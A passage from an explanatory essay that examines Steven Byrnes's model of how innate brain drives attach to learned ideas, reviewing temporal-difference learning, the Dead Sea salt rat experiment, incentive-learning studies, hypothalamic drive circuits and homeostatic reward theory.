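For everything else, Byrnes relies on learning. His post *The “short-term predictor”* (2022) starts with a golfer who often gets hit in the face half a second after somebody shouts "Fore!" and soon starts to flinch at the shout. Byrnes attributes this to a learning circuit that outputs the command to flinch. A supervisory signal reaches the circuit just after the blow and indicates that a flinch would have been right. The circuit's other inputs, which Byrnes calls context, can come from almost anywhere in the brain.

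The circuit can be very simple. It could detect which context signals tend to arrive about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor signal and strengthen their connections to the output. Those signals would then trigger the flinch in time to be useful, while irrelevant ones would gain no influence.

This avoids the reference problem because the genome has to specify only the supervisor and the output. For a flinch, these are the nerves that signal pain in the face and the muscles that produce the movement, and innate wiring can reach both. The learning rule selects context signals by when they occur, so the genome doesn't need to predict what they represent. If the cells for "I am playing golf" are a good cue, they will start to influence the flinch wherever they are in the cortex. Similarly, the cells for cake could become connected to an innate reaction to sugar.

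A commenter on *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* describes a related method, which he calls proxy matching. A crude innate detector stands in for the intended target at a critical stage, while a learning circuit forms a much better representation of it. His example is imprinting in young birds, which can fail if the detector responds to the wrong thing. A gosling that hatches among people, for instance, may follow a person.

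Byrnes thinks the brain has both fixed reflexes and predictors of this kind. A predictor can learn about dangers that no ancestor met, such as the low ceiling of a particular cave. It also learns faster than it could by trial and error, because the supervisor indicates what the circuit should have done, not just that something went wrong. But a fixed reflex works from the start, while the golfer usually has to get hit before the predictor is useful.

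A commenter asked why a predictor couldn't begin with a few useful connections and then improve. Byrnes doubts that the human brain works this way, although he mentions some cells in the fruit fly that might. If it did, he says, the rule about learning from scratch would be wrong, but nothing important in the rest of his model would change. The brain would still need innate senses for its fixed reactions and a training signal for everything it learned. So evidence of some innate content in the cortex would not refute his explanation of how drives become attached to ideas.

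### Predicting further ahead

A warning of 0.3 seconds is enough for a flinch, but not for a trip to the bakery. In Byrnes's model, the warning can come earlier because the predictor's own output serves as its training signal most of the time.

He uses digestion as an example. A circuit in the Steering Subsystem controls the release of digestive enzymes and normally follows the predictor's output. The circuit overrides the predictor to release more enzymes if food arrives and there aren't enough, or to stop the release if enzymes have been flowing for a long time without food.

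Each override trains the predictor to give the right output a fraction of a second earlier. Between overrides, the circuit trains the predictor's output from a moment ago to match its current output. A prediction that becomes accurate just before a meal therefore trains the prediction before it, which trains the one before that. With enough experience, the predictor should anticipate the next override many minutes in advance.

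Letting a circuit train on its own output is risky because any steady output will count as correct until the next override. Commenters have also worried that signals in such a loop might grow out of control. Byrnes is optimistic that the circuit would work, but says he has only run through it in his head, not simulated it.

People can also plan a vacation a month ahead, which is about ten million steps of 0.3 seconds. Nobody could learn to do this if each vacation moved the prediction back by a single step. Byrnes proposes that the same idea can be active at both ends of a long gap. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is in a person's mind on the bus to the restaurant and again at the first bite. Once the predictor has connected that thought with food, it can respond to it on the bus next time.

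### From a thought to a decision

Byrnes combines these parts into a cycle that repeats with every thought. For someone passing a bakery, it would go like this:

1. The cortex produces a thought, such as "I'll go in and buy some cake".
2. A set of learned predictors, the Thought Assessors, responds to the thought. One predicts a sweet taste and another predicts salivation. A particularly important one predicts valence, the brain's running verdict on whether the present thought is good or bad.
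3. The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about hunger, pain and nausea.
4. The Steering Subsystem sets the actual valence, either by accepting the predicted valence or by overriding it.
5. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and can guide action. If it is negative, the thought gives way to another.

The Thought Assessors connect the two subsystems. A thought may involve cells all over the cortex, in a combination that has never occurred before. The Thought Assessors reduce it to a fixed set of signals, which Byrnes calls a scorecard. Everybody's scorecard has the same entries, so innate circuits can respond to it without access to the thought.

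This gives some cortical cells two functions. The cells that represent kittens shivering in the rain help a person recognize such a scene and reason about it. If they have also become a cue for the Thought Assessor that predicts crying, imagining the kittens can bring on tears. Byrnes points out that people can't salivate at will as they can wiggle a thumb, though they can influence such reactions by choosing what to think about. His model predicts this because each reaction is trained by a separate signal from the Steering Subsystem. But any system that gave people only indirect control over these reactions would feel much the same.

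The anatomical evidence for so many separate predictors is thin. Byrnes assigns most of the striatum to predicting valence, and places his dozens or hundreds of bodily predictors in the amygdala, the nucleus accumbens and a neighboring region called the lateral septum. He cites a 2023 study by Lischinsky and colleagues, who found that two small groups of cells in the amygdala become active in different circumstances and connect to different targets. Two groups are far fewer than dozens, and Byrnes admits that he has no very solid evidence either way.

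The idea that animals consider plans one after another has better support. Byrnes cites a 2007 study by Johnson and Redish, which found that when rats were at a fork in a maze, activity in the hippocampus represented first one path and then the other. This fits the cycle, but it doesn't show that a signal from the hypothalamus or brainstem determines which plan the animal keeps.

### How the bakery acquires its appeal

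To get someone to the cake, valence has to become attached to the steps that lead there. Reinforcement learning has a standard method for this, called temporal-difference learning, which updates an estimate each time the agent moves from one situation to the next:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

- s is the present situation and s′ is the next one.
- V(s) is the estimated value of the present situation, and the arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old estimate.
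- r is the reward that arrives during the step from s to s′.
- γ is the discount on later rewards, between 0 and 1.
- α is the learning rate, also between 0 and 1, which controls how far each experience moves the estimate.

The expression in brackets is the reward prediction error, the same quantity as δ for MuZero.

Suppose someone sees a bakery, enters it and eats a slice of cake. Eating brings a reward of 1, and the other two moments bring none. All the values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. The episode ends after the cake, so the value of what comes next is 0. The person repeats the visit three times, updating the values in order:

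| After visit | See bakery | Enter | Eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

On the first visit, only eating gains value: 0 + 0.5[1 + 0 − 0] = 0.5. On the second visit, entering leads to eating, which is already worth 0.5, so the value of entering becomes 0 + 0.5[0 + 0.5 − 0] = 0.25. On the third visit, the sight of the bakery gains value: 0 + 0.5[0 + 0.25 − 0] = 0.125. After many more visits, all three values would approach 1.

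The reward for seeing the bakery is still zero, but the sight of it now has a positive value. An innate reaction to sugar has become attached to a shop that didn't exist when the genes for that reaction evolved.

Learning can be faster if the three moments share an idea. Suppose "I'm getting cake" is active throughout the visit, and each moment's value depends only on that idea. The first bite would then raise the value of all three moments to 0.5 at once. But standing on the sidewalk daydreaming about cake would also be worth as much as going in.

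Byrnes proposes that thoughts gain value as they become more real, from idle musing to a plan to a decision, because each often comes shortly before the next. He used to be more specific about what "more real" means in the brain, but a commenter objected that vividly imagining a cake activates the idea of eating it much more than looking up a cash machine does, even though looking up the cash machine may be more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes rewrote the passage in January 2026 and now leaves the question open. He still assumes that some signal in the cortex distinguishes plans from fantasies, and that the Thought Assessors learn to use it. This seems plausible, since people can usually tell the two apart, but the explanation is incomplete without identifying the signal.

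*Social agency*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that ordering a cake involves planning with a learned world model. It suggests that Byrnes has learned from other people to associate thoughts of food with ordering it. That could well be true of a routine order, but it is less convincing when someone finds the bakery closed and works out an unfamiliar way to get a cake. Even a socially learned habit needs something to sustain it, so the objection challenges Byrnes's account of planning more than his account of why cake is appealing.

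The cake example has only one reward, so it doesn't show a difference between Byrnes's model and the textbook rule. The textbook V covers all future rewards, but Byrnes thinks predicted valence is closer to an estimate of the next override alone. The two can differ when an experience lasts. Forty seconds of pain from a stubbed toe adds up to twice as much as 20 seconds of the same pain, but Byrnes doesn't think of it as twice as bad. He thinks his version fits this more naturally, though he concedes that a more complicated reward function could make the textbook version fit too.

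### When the person feels sick

After the third visit, the thought of entering the bakery has a predicted valence of 0.5. On an ordinary day, the Steering Subsystem has no strong evidence of its own for or against going in, so it sets the actual valence to the predicted 0.5, and the person goes in.

Now suppose the person passes the bakery while feeling sick. The thought of going in still produces a predicted valence of 0.5, because what the person learned hasn't changed. But another Thought Assessor predicts that the thought will lead to eating, and the Steering Subsystem also receives signals of nausea. An innate circuit combines these two inputs and overrides the predicted valence, setting the actual valence to, say, −0.4. Another thought replaces the thought of going in, and the person walks on, still knowing where the bakery is and what it sells.

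An override is also a training signal, so one afternoon of nausea could almost eliminate the bakery's appeal even after the nausea passes. If the Thought Assessor were trained toward −0.4 at the same learning rate, the predicted valence of entering would fall to 0.5 + 0.5[−0.4 − 0.5] = 0.05. The model can avoid this if nausea is part of the context, because the Thought Assessor could then learn that entering is bad when the person feels sick and keep its usual prediction for other days. This requires the Learning Subsystem to receive signals about the state of the stomach, as the insula does.

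An override does not always determine what a person does. Byrnes imagines phoning a bakery while nauseous to order a cake for the following week. Placing the order feels slightly disgusting, even though he knows he will enjoy the cake. He might order it anyway, either because the predicted valence is strong enough or because he thinks of himself as someone who plans sensibly. The thought of himself as a sensible planner gets its own scorecard, and the Steering Subsystem may respond to it quite differently.

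### What the dopamine evidence supports

The best evidence for any part of this mechanism comes from Wolfram Schultz's recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys in the 1980s and 1990s. When a monkey received juice unexpectedly, the neurons fired a burst. Once the monkey had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the neurons fired the burst at the signal and responded little to the juice itself. If the juice then failed to arrive, they fired less than usual when it was due. Peter Dayan and Read Montague recognized this pattern as the reward prediction error of temporal-difference learning, and the resulting 1997 paper became a foundation of the field.

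The cake example follows the same pattern. The error at the first bite is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the second and 0.25 on the third, as the cake becomes less surprising. If the shop assistant dropped the cake just before the first bite on the fourth visit, the error would be about −0.9.

These recordings are good evidence that the brain compares rewards with learned expectations, although not all dopamine neurons behave this way. They are much weaker evidence for the rest of Byrnes's model. The error depends on r, but measuring the error doesn't show which part of the brain supplies r. The same bursts could occur if part of the cortex made the juice rewarding. An experiment with a single drop of juice also can't distinguish the textbook rule from Byrnes's version, because both predict the same error.

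The table separates the steps with strong evidence from those that are mainly Byrnes's proposal.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A midbrain circuit triggers escape from a looming shape | Established, but the amygdala's role is disputed |
| Animals learn to react before the event that calls for the reaction | Established by conditioning experiments |
| Many dopamine neurons signal something close to a reward prediction error | Established |
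| The striatum uses this signal to learn values | Widely accepted |
| A thought alone can activate the learned predictors | Plausible, and supported mainly by introspection |
| Dozens or more separate predictors each have their own training signal | Byrnes's hypothesis, with scattered anatomical support |
| The Steering Subsystem either accepts the predicted valence or overrides it | Byrnes's hypothesis |
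| The resulting valence determines whether a thought persists | Byrnes's hypothesis |

The override matters most for the test of independent change. If the brain had only the values in the cake example, a person who felt sick for the first time would go into the bakery as usual and learn to avoid it only after a bad experience. With an override, the cake can lose its appeal at once. Experimenters can look for the same sudden change in animals, as they have with rats that suddenly became short of salt.

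## Testing whether caring can change while knowledge stays the same

Rats normally dislike very salty water, but a rat that is short of sodium enjoys the taste. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used this to test whether an animal's attitude to something can reverse before the animal could have learned that the thing has become good.

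### The Dead Sea salt experiment

The experiment used 12 rats, each with a thin tube leading into its mouth. From time to time, a metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then the tube delivered a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever, on the opposite wall, came out with a different sound and was followed by sugar water. A third was followed by nothing. Nothing the rats did affected the squirts, so the levers worked only as signals.

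The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected them with two drugs that produce the brain signals of severe sodium shortage, a state the rats had supposedly never been in. The next day the levers came out again, but no liquid followed.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared. Within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it, and they pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behavior toward the other two levers did not change. They did not taste the strong salt solution again until later that day, and this time they responded mostly with the tongue and paw movements that rats make when they enjoy a taste. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, they had lost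 much of their attraction to the lever, although they had not tasted the solution in the meantime.

Twelve rats is a small sample, but the change was large and happened in nearly all of them. If the drugs had only made the rats excitable or forgetful, they should have treated the other levers differently too. The rats apparently still knew which lever went with salt, but their attitude to it reversed.

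### Why one learned number is not enough

The rule from the cake example can't explain this. Suppose training had given the salt lever a value of −0.9. The injections would not change that value, so the rats should have avoided the lever when it next appeared. After one appearance without salt, a learning rate of 0.5 would raise the value only to −0.9 + 0.5[0 + 0.9] = −0.45. The rats should have become less afraid of the lever over several trials, with no reason to nibble it.

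One way to repair the rule is to add a term for the state of the body. Zhang and colleagues (2009) proposed this in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, and Robinson and Berridge apply it to the salt lever. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Ṽ(s) is how attractive the cue is now, r is the value learned in the past, and κ depends on the animal's present state. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. If r is −1 and κ rises to 10, with nothing further expected, Ṽ(s) is −1 + 2.3 = 1.3 (using natural logarithms), so the cue has become attractive.

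In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) concede that this formula describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it. The formula also has to raise κ for the salt lever but not for the sugar lever, which requires the brain to have learned that the salt lever predicts saltiness. Having learned only that the lever predicts something bad would not be enough, because "bad" doesn't specify which bodily need might make it good.

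Byrnes (2024) proposes a mechanism in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. One learned predictor in the rat forecasts valence, and it forecasts negative valence for the salt lever. Another forecasts the taste of salt. Neither forecast changes after the injections. But the hypothalamus and brainstem contain an innate rule that expecting salt is good when the body is short of sodium, so they override the negative valence forecast.

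This fits the experiment well, and it gives Byrnes a reason to believe in several separate predictors, an idea that otherwise has rather little support. Dayan and Berridge agree with him that the brain combines a learned prediction of saltiness with information about the body's state, and they call this process "model-based". Byrnes objects to the term because it covers both a learned model of the world and an innate rule, which he considers as different as two things in a brain can be.

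The disagreement is partly about words, but one experiment bears on where the process happens. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 study by Wirsig and Grill in which rats without a neocortex still responded differently to something they had learned about salt once they needed sodium. So the neocortex isn't necessary for the reversal, as Byrnes would predict. But the rats still had an amygdala and a striatum, which he also counts as learning structures.

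### What the salt experiment leaves open

The injections acted on more than the Steering Subsystem. Robinson and Berridge note that aldosterone, one of the hormones released during sodium shortage, acts on cells in the central amygdala as well as in the hindbrain. Byrnes puts the central amygdala in the Learning Subsystem. The reversal could therefore begin partly in the Learning Subsystem, and the behavior alone can't rule this out.

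Robinson and Berridge also measured brain activity in 21 other rats using Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. The combination of the salt lever and sodium shortage produced the largest increase in Fos in the nucleus accumbens. It also raised Fos in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain with many dopamine neurons, whereas sodium shortage without the lever did not raise it significantly there. This suggests that the cue and the bodily state act together. But Fos builds up too slowly to show which region responded first, so it can't identify the source of the new value.

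Byrnes himself suggests that the rats may have learned earlier in life that salty food is good when they are short of sodium. They may have been slightly short of it now and then while growing up, and their ordinary feed presumably contained some salt. They could then have extended the lesson to a much stronger solution. He doesn't think this is the most likely explanation, but if it is right, the experiment shows generalization by a learned value function and provides little evidence about innate rules.

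The experiment also has a more basic limit as evidence about a goal module. On Byrnes's account, the rat always had the rule "salt is good when sodium is low", and the drugs changed only the information that the rule received. Similarly, someone who puts on a coat when the weather turns cold has not acquired a new goal in any deep sense. The goal slot that Carlsmith described would accept any goal, including one that evolution never provided, and nobody has tried to give a rat such a goal.

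### When rats have to taste first

Other experiments seem to contradict the salt result. In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) first let each rat try a flavored drink, either while thirsty or while not thirsty. They then trained the rats, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. After training, they let half the rats have as much water as they wanted, and counted how often the rats pressed the lever when it no longer delivered anything.

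If a change in bodily state were enough, all the rats that were no longer thirsty would have pressed less. The table combines two versions of the experiment, with 32 rats in all.

| State when the rat first tried the drink | State at the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
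| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

When they were no longer thirsty, rats that had only ever had the drink while thirsty kept working for it at full speed. Only rats that had already tried it while not thirsty, and found how little it appealed to them then, slowed down. In a further experiment, 36 rats could press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another, and each rat had tried one drink while thirsty and the other while not. Once they had plenty of water, they cut back mainly on the action that had earned the drink they had tried while not thirsty. A general loss of interest in the cage can't explain why they cut back on one action more than the other.

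Psychologists call this process incentive learning, and it works in the other direction too. In the late 1980s, Dickinson and Dawson showed that rats trained while hungry to earn both sugar water and food pellets did not favor the sugar water when they became thirsty, unless they had drunk it while thirsty before.

Rats seem to know at once that salt is good when they need sodium, but have to discover that a drink is less appealing when they aren't thirsty. Byrnes thinks the main difference is how soon the outcome follows. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the squirt of salt water came as the lever withdrew. A rat that earns a drink has to press the lever, walk to the dispenser and push open a flap. Byrnes proposes that predictions of particular bodily events, such as a taste, fade quickly when other steps come first, while predictions of valence extend much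 further ahead. When the rat presses the lever, its hypothalamus and brainstem would receive a strong signal that the plan is good but almost no signal that it involves drinking, so nothing would trigger an override.

The best evidence that caring can change while knowledge stays the same was found by accident. In a 1992 study by Balleine, rats trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing the lever but did not open the flap to the food. Both actions were learned and led to the same food, but only the one just before the food changed with the rat's hunger. The smell of food at the flap might explain this difference, but a more systematic study in 1995 again found that experience mattered more for the earlier action.

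Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon, and he felt no nausea until he saw the fruit on the stalls. When he put some in his mouth, he gagged. Byrnes used this story to support his proposal, but in January 2026 he added that he had oversimplified. After the second bad experience, just thinking of watermelon when none was nearby would probably have made Dickinson nauseous. At least in people, some bodily predictions must reach further ahead than Byrnes had allowed.

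Salt provides a harder test, because rats sometimes press a lever more when they are short of sodium, even though salt water is several steps away. Dickinson and Nicholas (1983) put salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats the lever opened the salt door, and for others it opened the plain one. When the rats were later short of sodium, both groups pressed equally often. Byrnes suggests that the cage as a whole had come to predict salt, which made almost any idea that occurred to the rats seem promising. This explanation is convenient for him, but it does account for why rats pressed just as often when the lever had never brought them salt.

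Dayan and Berridge describe another possible explanation, proposed by Daw and colleagues. The rat can work out the new value of the drink but isn't sure of it, so an older habit controls its lever pressing until it tastes the drink and becomes sure. Flavor also matters, since thirsty rats adjust immediately when the sugar water is weaker, perhaps because it tastes like the plain water they have always drunk when thirsty.

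The two kinds of change may also depend on different chemistry. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) found in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes* that a drug that blocks dopamine receptors stopped a cue from making rats work harder for food. Dayan and Berridge cite the same study as evidence that rats can still learn a food's new value by tasting it when dopamine is blocked. Dopamine's part in salt appetite is less clear. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the response of dopamine neurons to salt depends on whether the animal needs sodium, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect the animals' appetite for salt.

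If Byrnes is right about these experiments, they favor a real division between the two subsystems. A thirsty rat's hypothalamus and brainstem contain the rule that drinking is good, and its Learning Subsystem contains the knowledge that the lever leads to a drink, but the rat fails to combine them when it acts. An animal that stored its wants and its knowledge together should not make that mistake.

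But the same experiments count against a simple goal module. The rats still valued the drink as they had before, even after the drive that created that value had changed. They lost the old valuation only when experience changed something in the Learning Subsystem. This agrees with the evidence from Mannella and colleagues that the amygdala updates a food's value and the insula stores it.

### Switching on a drive directly

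A drug that alters the whole body is an imprecise way to change a motive. In the past two decades, experimenters have learned to activate or silence a single type of neuron in a mouse, often with light. The hypothalamus suits this approach because it contains many specialized cell types. The results for feeding, parenting, aggression and social contact are striking, but they are easy to overinterpret. A stimulated mouse that eats might want food, find eating more rewarding, or just be chewing.

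Hunger is the clearest case. A small population of neurons in the hypothalamus produces agouti-related protein (AgRP). *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* describes how these neurons monitor the body's energy supply, partly through leptin, a hormone released by fat cells. Aponte and colleagues (2011) used light to activate AgRP neurons in well-fed mice. Activating about 800 of them was enough to make a mouse eat voraciously within minutes. The mice needed no training and did not drink more.

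These neurons seem more likely to create a lasting motive that other circuits act on than to command chewing directly. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* notes that stimulating them also makes animals look for food. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* reports that when a naturally hungry animal sees or smells food, the neurons fall quiet within seconds, often before the first bite, and stay quiet through the meal. A direct command to chew would have to continue while the animal chewed.

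Researchers disagree about how that motive feels to the animal, if it feels like anything. According to the first of those two papers, the neurons make food more rewarding. Betley and colleagues (2015) found that mice avoided places and flavors paired with activity in the same neurons, as though hunger were unpleasant and eating brought relief. Both could be true, since an unpleasant state can make whatever relieves it more attractive. In either case, the neurons affect what the mouse is trying to achieve.

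*Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance* reports that adult mice may starve when their AgRP neurons are destroyed. *Plasticity of the Melanocortin System* traces this loss of appetite to a hindbrain area that handles taste and signals from the internal organs. AgRP neurons normally restrain that area, so the mice may have stopped eating because food had become unpleasant. The experiment can't easily distinguish this from losing the wish to eat, because the behavior would look the same.

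Parenting in mice depends on cells in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, that contain a substance called galanin. Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups. When Wu and colleagues (2014) activated the galanin cells in such males, the males attacked less and groomed the pups instead. Destroying the cells severely impaired parental care in both sexes. Grooming is partly a motor routine, as Kohl and colleagues (2018) found in a later study from the same laboratory. Galanin cells with fibers to the periaqueductal gray promoted grooming, while those with fibers to the ventral tegmental area made mice more willing to cross a barrier to reach pups. This small group of neurons therefore controls both the motivation to reach pups and some of the movements used to care for them.

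The ventromedial hypothalamus contributes to a male mouse's motive to attack as well as to the attack itself. When Lin and colleagues (2011) used light to activate cells there, male mice attacked other males, females and even an inflated glove. Silencing the area reduced fighting. The light may have created an urge to fight so strong that any target would do, or it may simply have triggered biting. To separate these possibilities, Falkner and colleagues (2016) let male mice work for a chance to attack a weaker male. Cells in the same area became active while the mice were still seeking the encounter. Stimulating the area made the mice seek the encounter sooner, and inactivating the area made them seek it less.

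The newest example is the need for company. Ding Liu and colleagues (2025) studied mice that seek more contact than usual after spending time alone, much as a hungry animal eats more after a fast. In the preoptic part of the hypothalamus, they found one group of cells that is active during isolation and promotes the search for company. Another group becomes active on reunion and acts more like a signal that the mouse has had enough. The mice needed touch to satisfy the need. This illustrates how an innate circuit can serve a complicated need with a simple signal, because the genome can wire a circuit to respond to touch but not to a concept like friendship.

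In people, this kind of evidence comes mostly from isolated surgical cases, such as a patient who had a panic attack when surgeons stimulated the ventromedial hypothalamus.

All four sets of experiments show that a small part of the Steering Subsystem can quickly change what a mouse does and, in most cases, what it seeks. They are weaker evidence that the mouse's knowledge stays the same, because hardly any of them tested it. A mouse that picks food over water can evidently still tell the two apart, but the mouse that attacked a glove might have been confused about what it was attacking. A better experiment would be to teach a mouse the layout of a maze, switch a drive on or off, and then test its memory of the maze with an unrelated reward.

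### Animals and children with little or no cortex

If drives are separate from learned knowledge, it should also be possible to take away much of the knowledge and leave the drives. Bjursten and colleagues (1976) removed the cerebral cortex of newborn kittens and raised them to adulthood. The cats ate, drank and groomed themselves. Females showed normal sexual behavior and cared for their young. Two of the cats learned to choose between visual signals in a T-shaped maze, so their behavior wasn't limited to fixed reflexes.

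Something similar can happen in people with hydranencephaly, in which damage before birth destroys most of the two cerebral hemispheres and fluid fills the space. Bjorn Merker (2007) spent a week with five families who had young children with the condition. The children had severe disabilities, but they smiled and laughed when they were pleased, and fussed or arched their backs when they weren't. They had favorite toys, tunes and people, and some had learned to switch on a toy or kick at hanging objects to make a noise.

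Both cases are weaker evidence than they first appear. Surgery on a newborn may spare fragments of cortex, and children with hydranencephaly often keep some at the back and underside of the brain. Merker argued that these remnants probably do little, because the children tend to respond better to sound than to sight even though the spared tissue more often belongs to visual areas than to auditory ones. His argument is reasonable but indirect. He made his observations among families who knew the children well and may have interpreted their behavior generously. Brains that lose their cortex so early may also reorganize, so we can't infer from them what the same structures do in an ordinary adult.

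Removing the cortex removes only part of the Learning Subsystem, which in Byrnes's model also includes the striatum and cerebellum. The cats probably learned the maze using the parts that remained. Their behavior shows that simple motives can survive without a cortex, but not whether motives can survive without any learning structures.

Even so, these cases complement the work on hypothalamic cells. Changing the hypothalamus can alter a motive in an animal whose cortex is untouched, and losing the cortex can leave hunger, sex and parental care largely intact. Neuroscientists give special weight to such two-way evidence because one kind of damage alone might disrupt whichever function is most fragile.

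### How far the brain passes

For simple drives, the brain passes the test of independent change fairly well. It passes the strict form when a bodily need is involved and the outcome is close at hand. In the salt experiment, for example, the new concern took effect at once and the rats kept their knowledge of the levers. When the outcome is several actions away, the brain often passes only the loose form, and the animal keeps pursuing what it used to want until experience corrects it. AlphaZero would do the same if an engineer reversed its scoring in the middle of a game.

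What would happen to an adult human value is much less clear. Salt is an easy case because the tongue detects it directly and, if Byrnes is right, one learned predictor is devoted to it. A concern for fairness or a wish to get out of debt isn't tied to a single taste or bodily need. Suppose a drug abolished someone's innate desire for approval. On Byrnes's model, ideas that still depended on an immediate expectation of approval should quickly lose their appeal. A career taken up years ago to impress a parent might keep its appeal for a long time, because its value would by now be stored in what the person had learned.

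Experimenters could look for the same pattern in mice. They could train mice to take a long route to a companion, silence the cells that are active during isolation, and see whether the mice lose interest at the start of the route or only when they reach the companion. If the mice set off as eagerly as before and lost interest only on arrival, changing a drive would not be enough to change a distant goal, even in a mouse. Later putting food at the end of the same route would show whether the mice still knew the way.

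## Judging whether the innate drives form one objective

The experiments on hunger, parenting, aggression and company each changed only one drive. Outside the laboratory, a mouse can be hungry, thirsty, lonely and afraid at the same time. To pass the single-objective test, the Steering Subsystem would have to combine all of these drives into one goal, much as MuZero's reward function makes winning the only goal in chess.

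### A bundle of drives

On one view, the drives are separate mechanisms with no common objective. Evolution added them at different times for different reasons, and each has its own trigger and strength. Chen and Macosko compare the Steering Subsystem to business logic, the part of a company's software that handles arbitrary rules, such as tax codes, one at a time. They list human aversions ranging from itch, nausea and bitter tastes to loneliness and embarrassment. They also cite case reports of people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity during stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus.

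The drives change in strength over a lifetime. Chen and Macosko mention puberty, body fat and social dominance as triggers that change which drives take priority.

The best-known list of such drives comes from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who proposed that all mammals share seven emotional systems. He wrote their names in capitals to mark them as technical terms:

- SEEKING, which makes an animal explore and pursue rewards
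- RAGE
- FEAR
- LUST
- CARE, the nurturing of young
- PANIC, the distress of separation, which he also called GRIEF
- PLAY, especially rough-and-tumble play

Panksepp relied heavily on experiments in which electrical stimulation deep in the brain made animals act as if they were angry, frightened or eager. Few neuroscientists doubt those results, but researchers disagree about his list. It leaves out hunger, thirst and disgust, which Panksepp classed as bodily or sensory feelings, though some researchers have argued that disgust belongs on it. SEEKING also seems more like general machinery for pursuing goals than another goal, because an animal uses it to look for food, a mate or a lost pup.

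The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett raises a deeper objection, that emotions don't each have a dedicated circuit. She thinks people construct emotions such as fear from more general ingredients, including learned concepts. Joseph LeDoux, who studies learned fear, accepts that mammals have innate circuits for defense and other needs, but doubts that these circuits produce conscious feelings by themselves. His doubt matters little here, since a drive could direct behavior without any feeling. Barrett's objection matters more because, if the circuits overlap heavily, the number of drives depends partly on how one divides them. Panksepp's seven would then be better treated as examples than as a complete list.

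The drives all evolved to help animals leave descendants, but that doesn't show that they have a single objective. It explains why the drives exist, not what they make an animal pursue. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the migration and the plants' growth have become less synchronized, but the caribou still migrate by day length. An animal whose goal was to leave descendants would have a reason to adjust its timing.

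### Why the drives might share a currency

A mouse usually can't eat, drink and hide at once. *Need-based prioritization of behavior* points out that an animal has to choose when satisfying its different wants would take incompatible actions. Many researchers conclude that the brain must convert food, water and safety into a common currency to compare them. Chen and Macosko accept this too. They describe the Steering Subsystem as both an inventory of drives and an arbiter between them, so the bundle view and the unified view are compatible up to a point.

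However, an animal can choose between needs without a common currency. It could always attend to the most severe need, or follow a fixed order in which escape comes before water and water before food. Either rule would always produce a decision without determining how much food makes up for missing a drink. A common currency implies such an exchange rate, so a thirsty animal that has one should give up a sip of water for a large enough meal.

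Brain imaging in people provides some support for a shared scale. *Exploring partially shared valuation-related neural responses between abstract desirability and food incentive* reports that regions in the middle of the frontal lobes were involved both when people judged how desirable abstract things were and when they evaluated food. As the paper notes, this overlap does not show that the brain represents the two in the same way. One region can contain many different circuits. These regions are also part of the cortex, so even identical representations there would not show that the drives are combined in the Steering Subsystem.

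### Reward as movement toward a set point

The most precise version of the unified view comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They start from the fact that the body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near preferred levels, or set points. They treat the state of the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each quantity. "Drive" is their name for the distance between that point and the set points, and reward is the amount by which an outcome shortens the distance:

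r = D(before) − D(after)

In the simplest version with several needs, D is ordinary straight-line distance. For an animal with only two needs, this is:

D = √(hunger² + thirst²)

Suppose an animal has a hunger deficit of 3 and a thirst deficit of 4. Its distance from the set points is √(9 + 16) = 5.

| Hunger | Thirst | What the animal does | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
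| 3 | 4 | Drinks until it is no longer thirsty | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | Eats until it is no longer hungry | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | Drinks until it is no longer thirsty | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The same drink earns a reward of 4 when the animal isn't hungry and only 2 when it is. Keramati and Gutkin count this as a strength of the theory, because a severe need often reduces an animal's interest in other things. Hunger inhibits sexual behavior, for example, and animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus.

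The theory also specifies how to trade off one need against another. If the animal can have either a full meal or a sip that lowers its thirst from 4 to 3, the meal gives a reward of 1 and the sip gives 5 − √18, or about 0.76. The animal should therefore eat, even though thirst is the larger deficit, whereas an animal that always attended to its worst need would take the sip.

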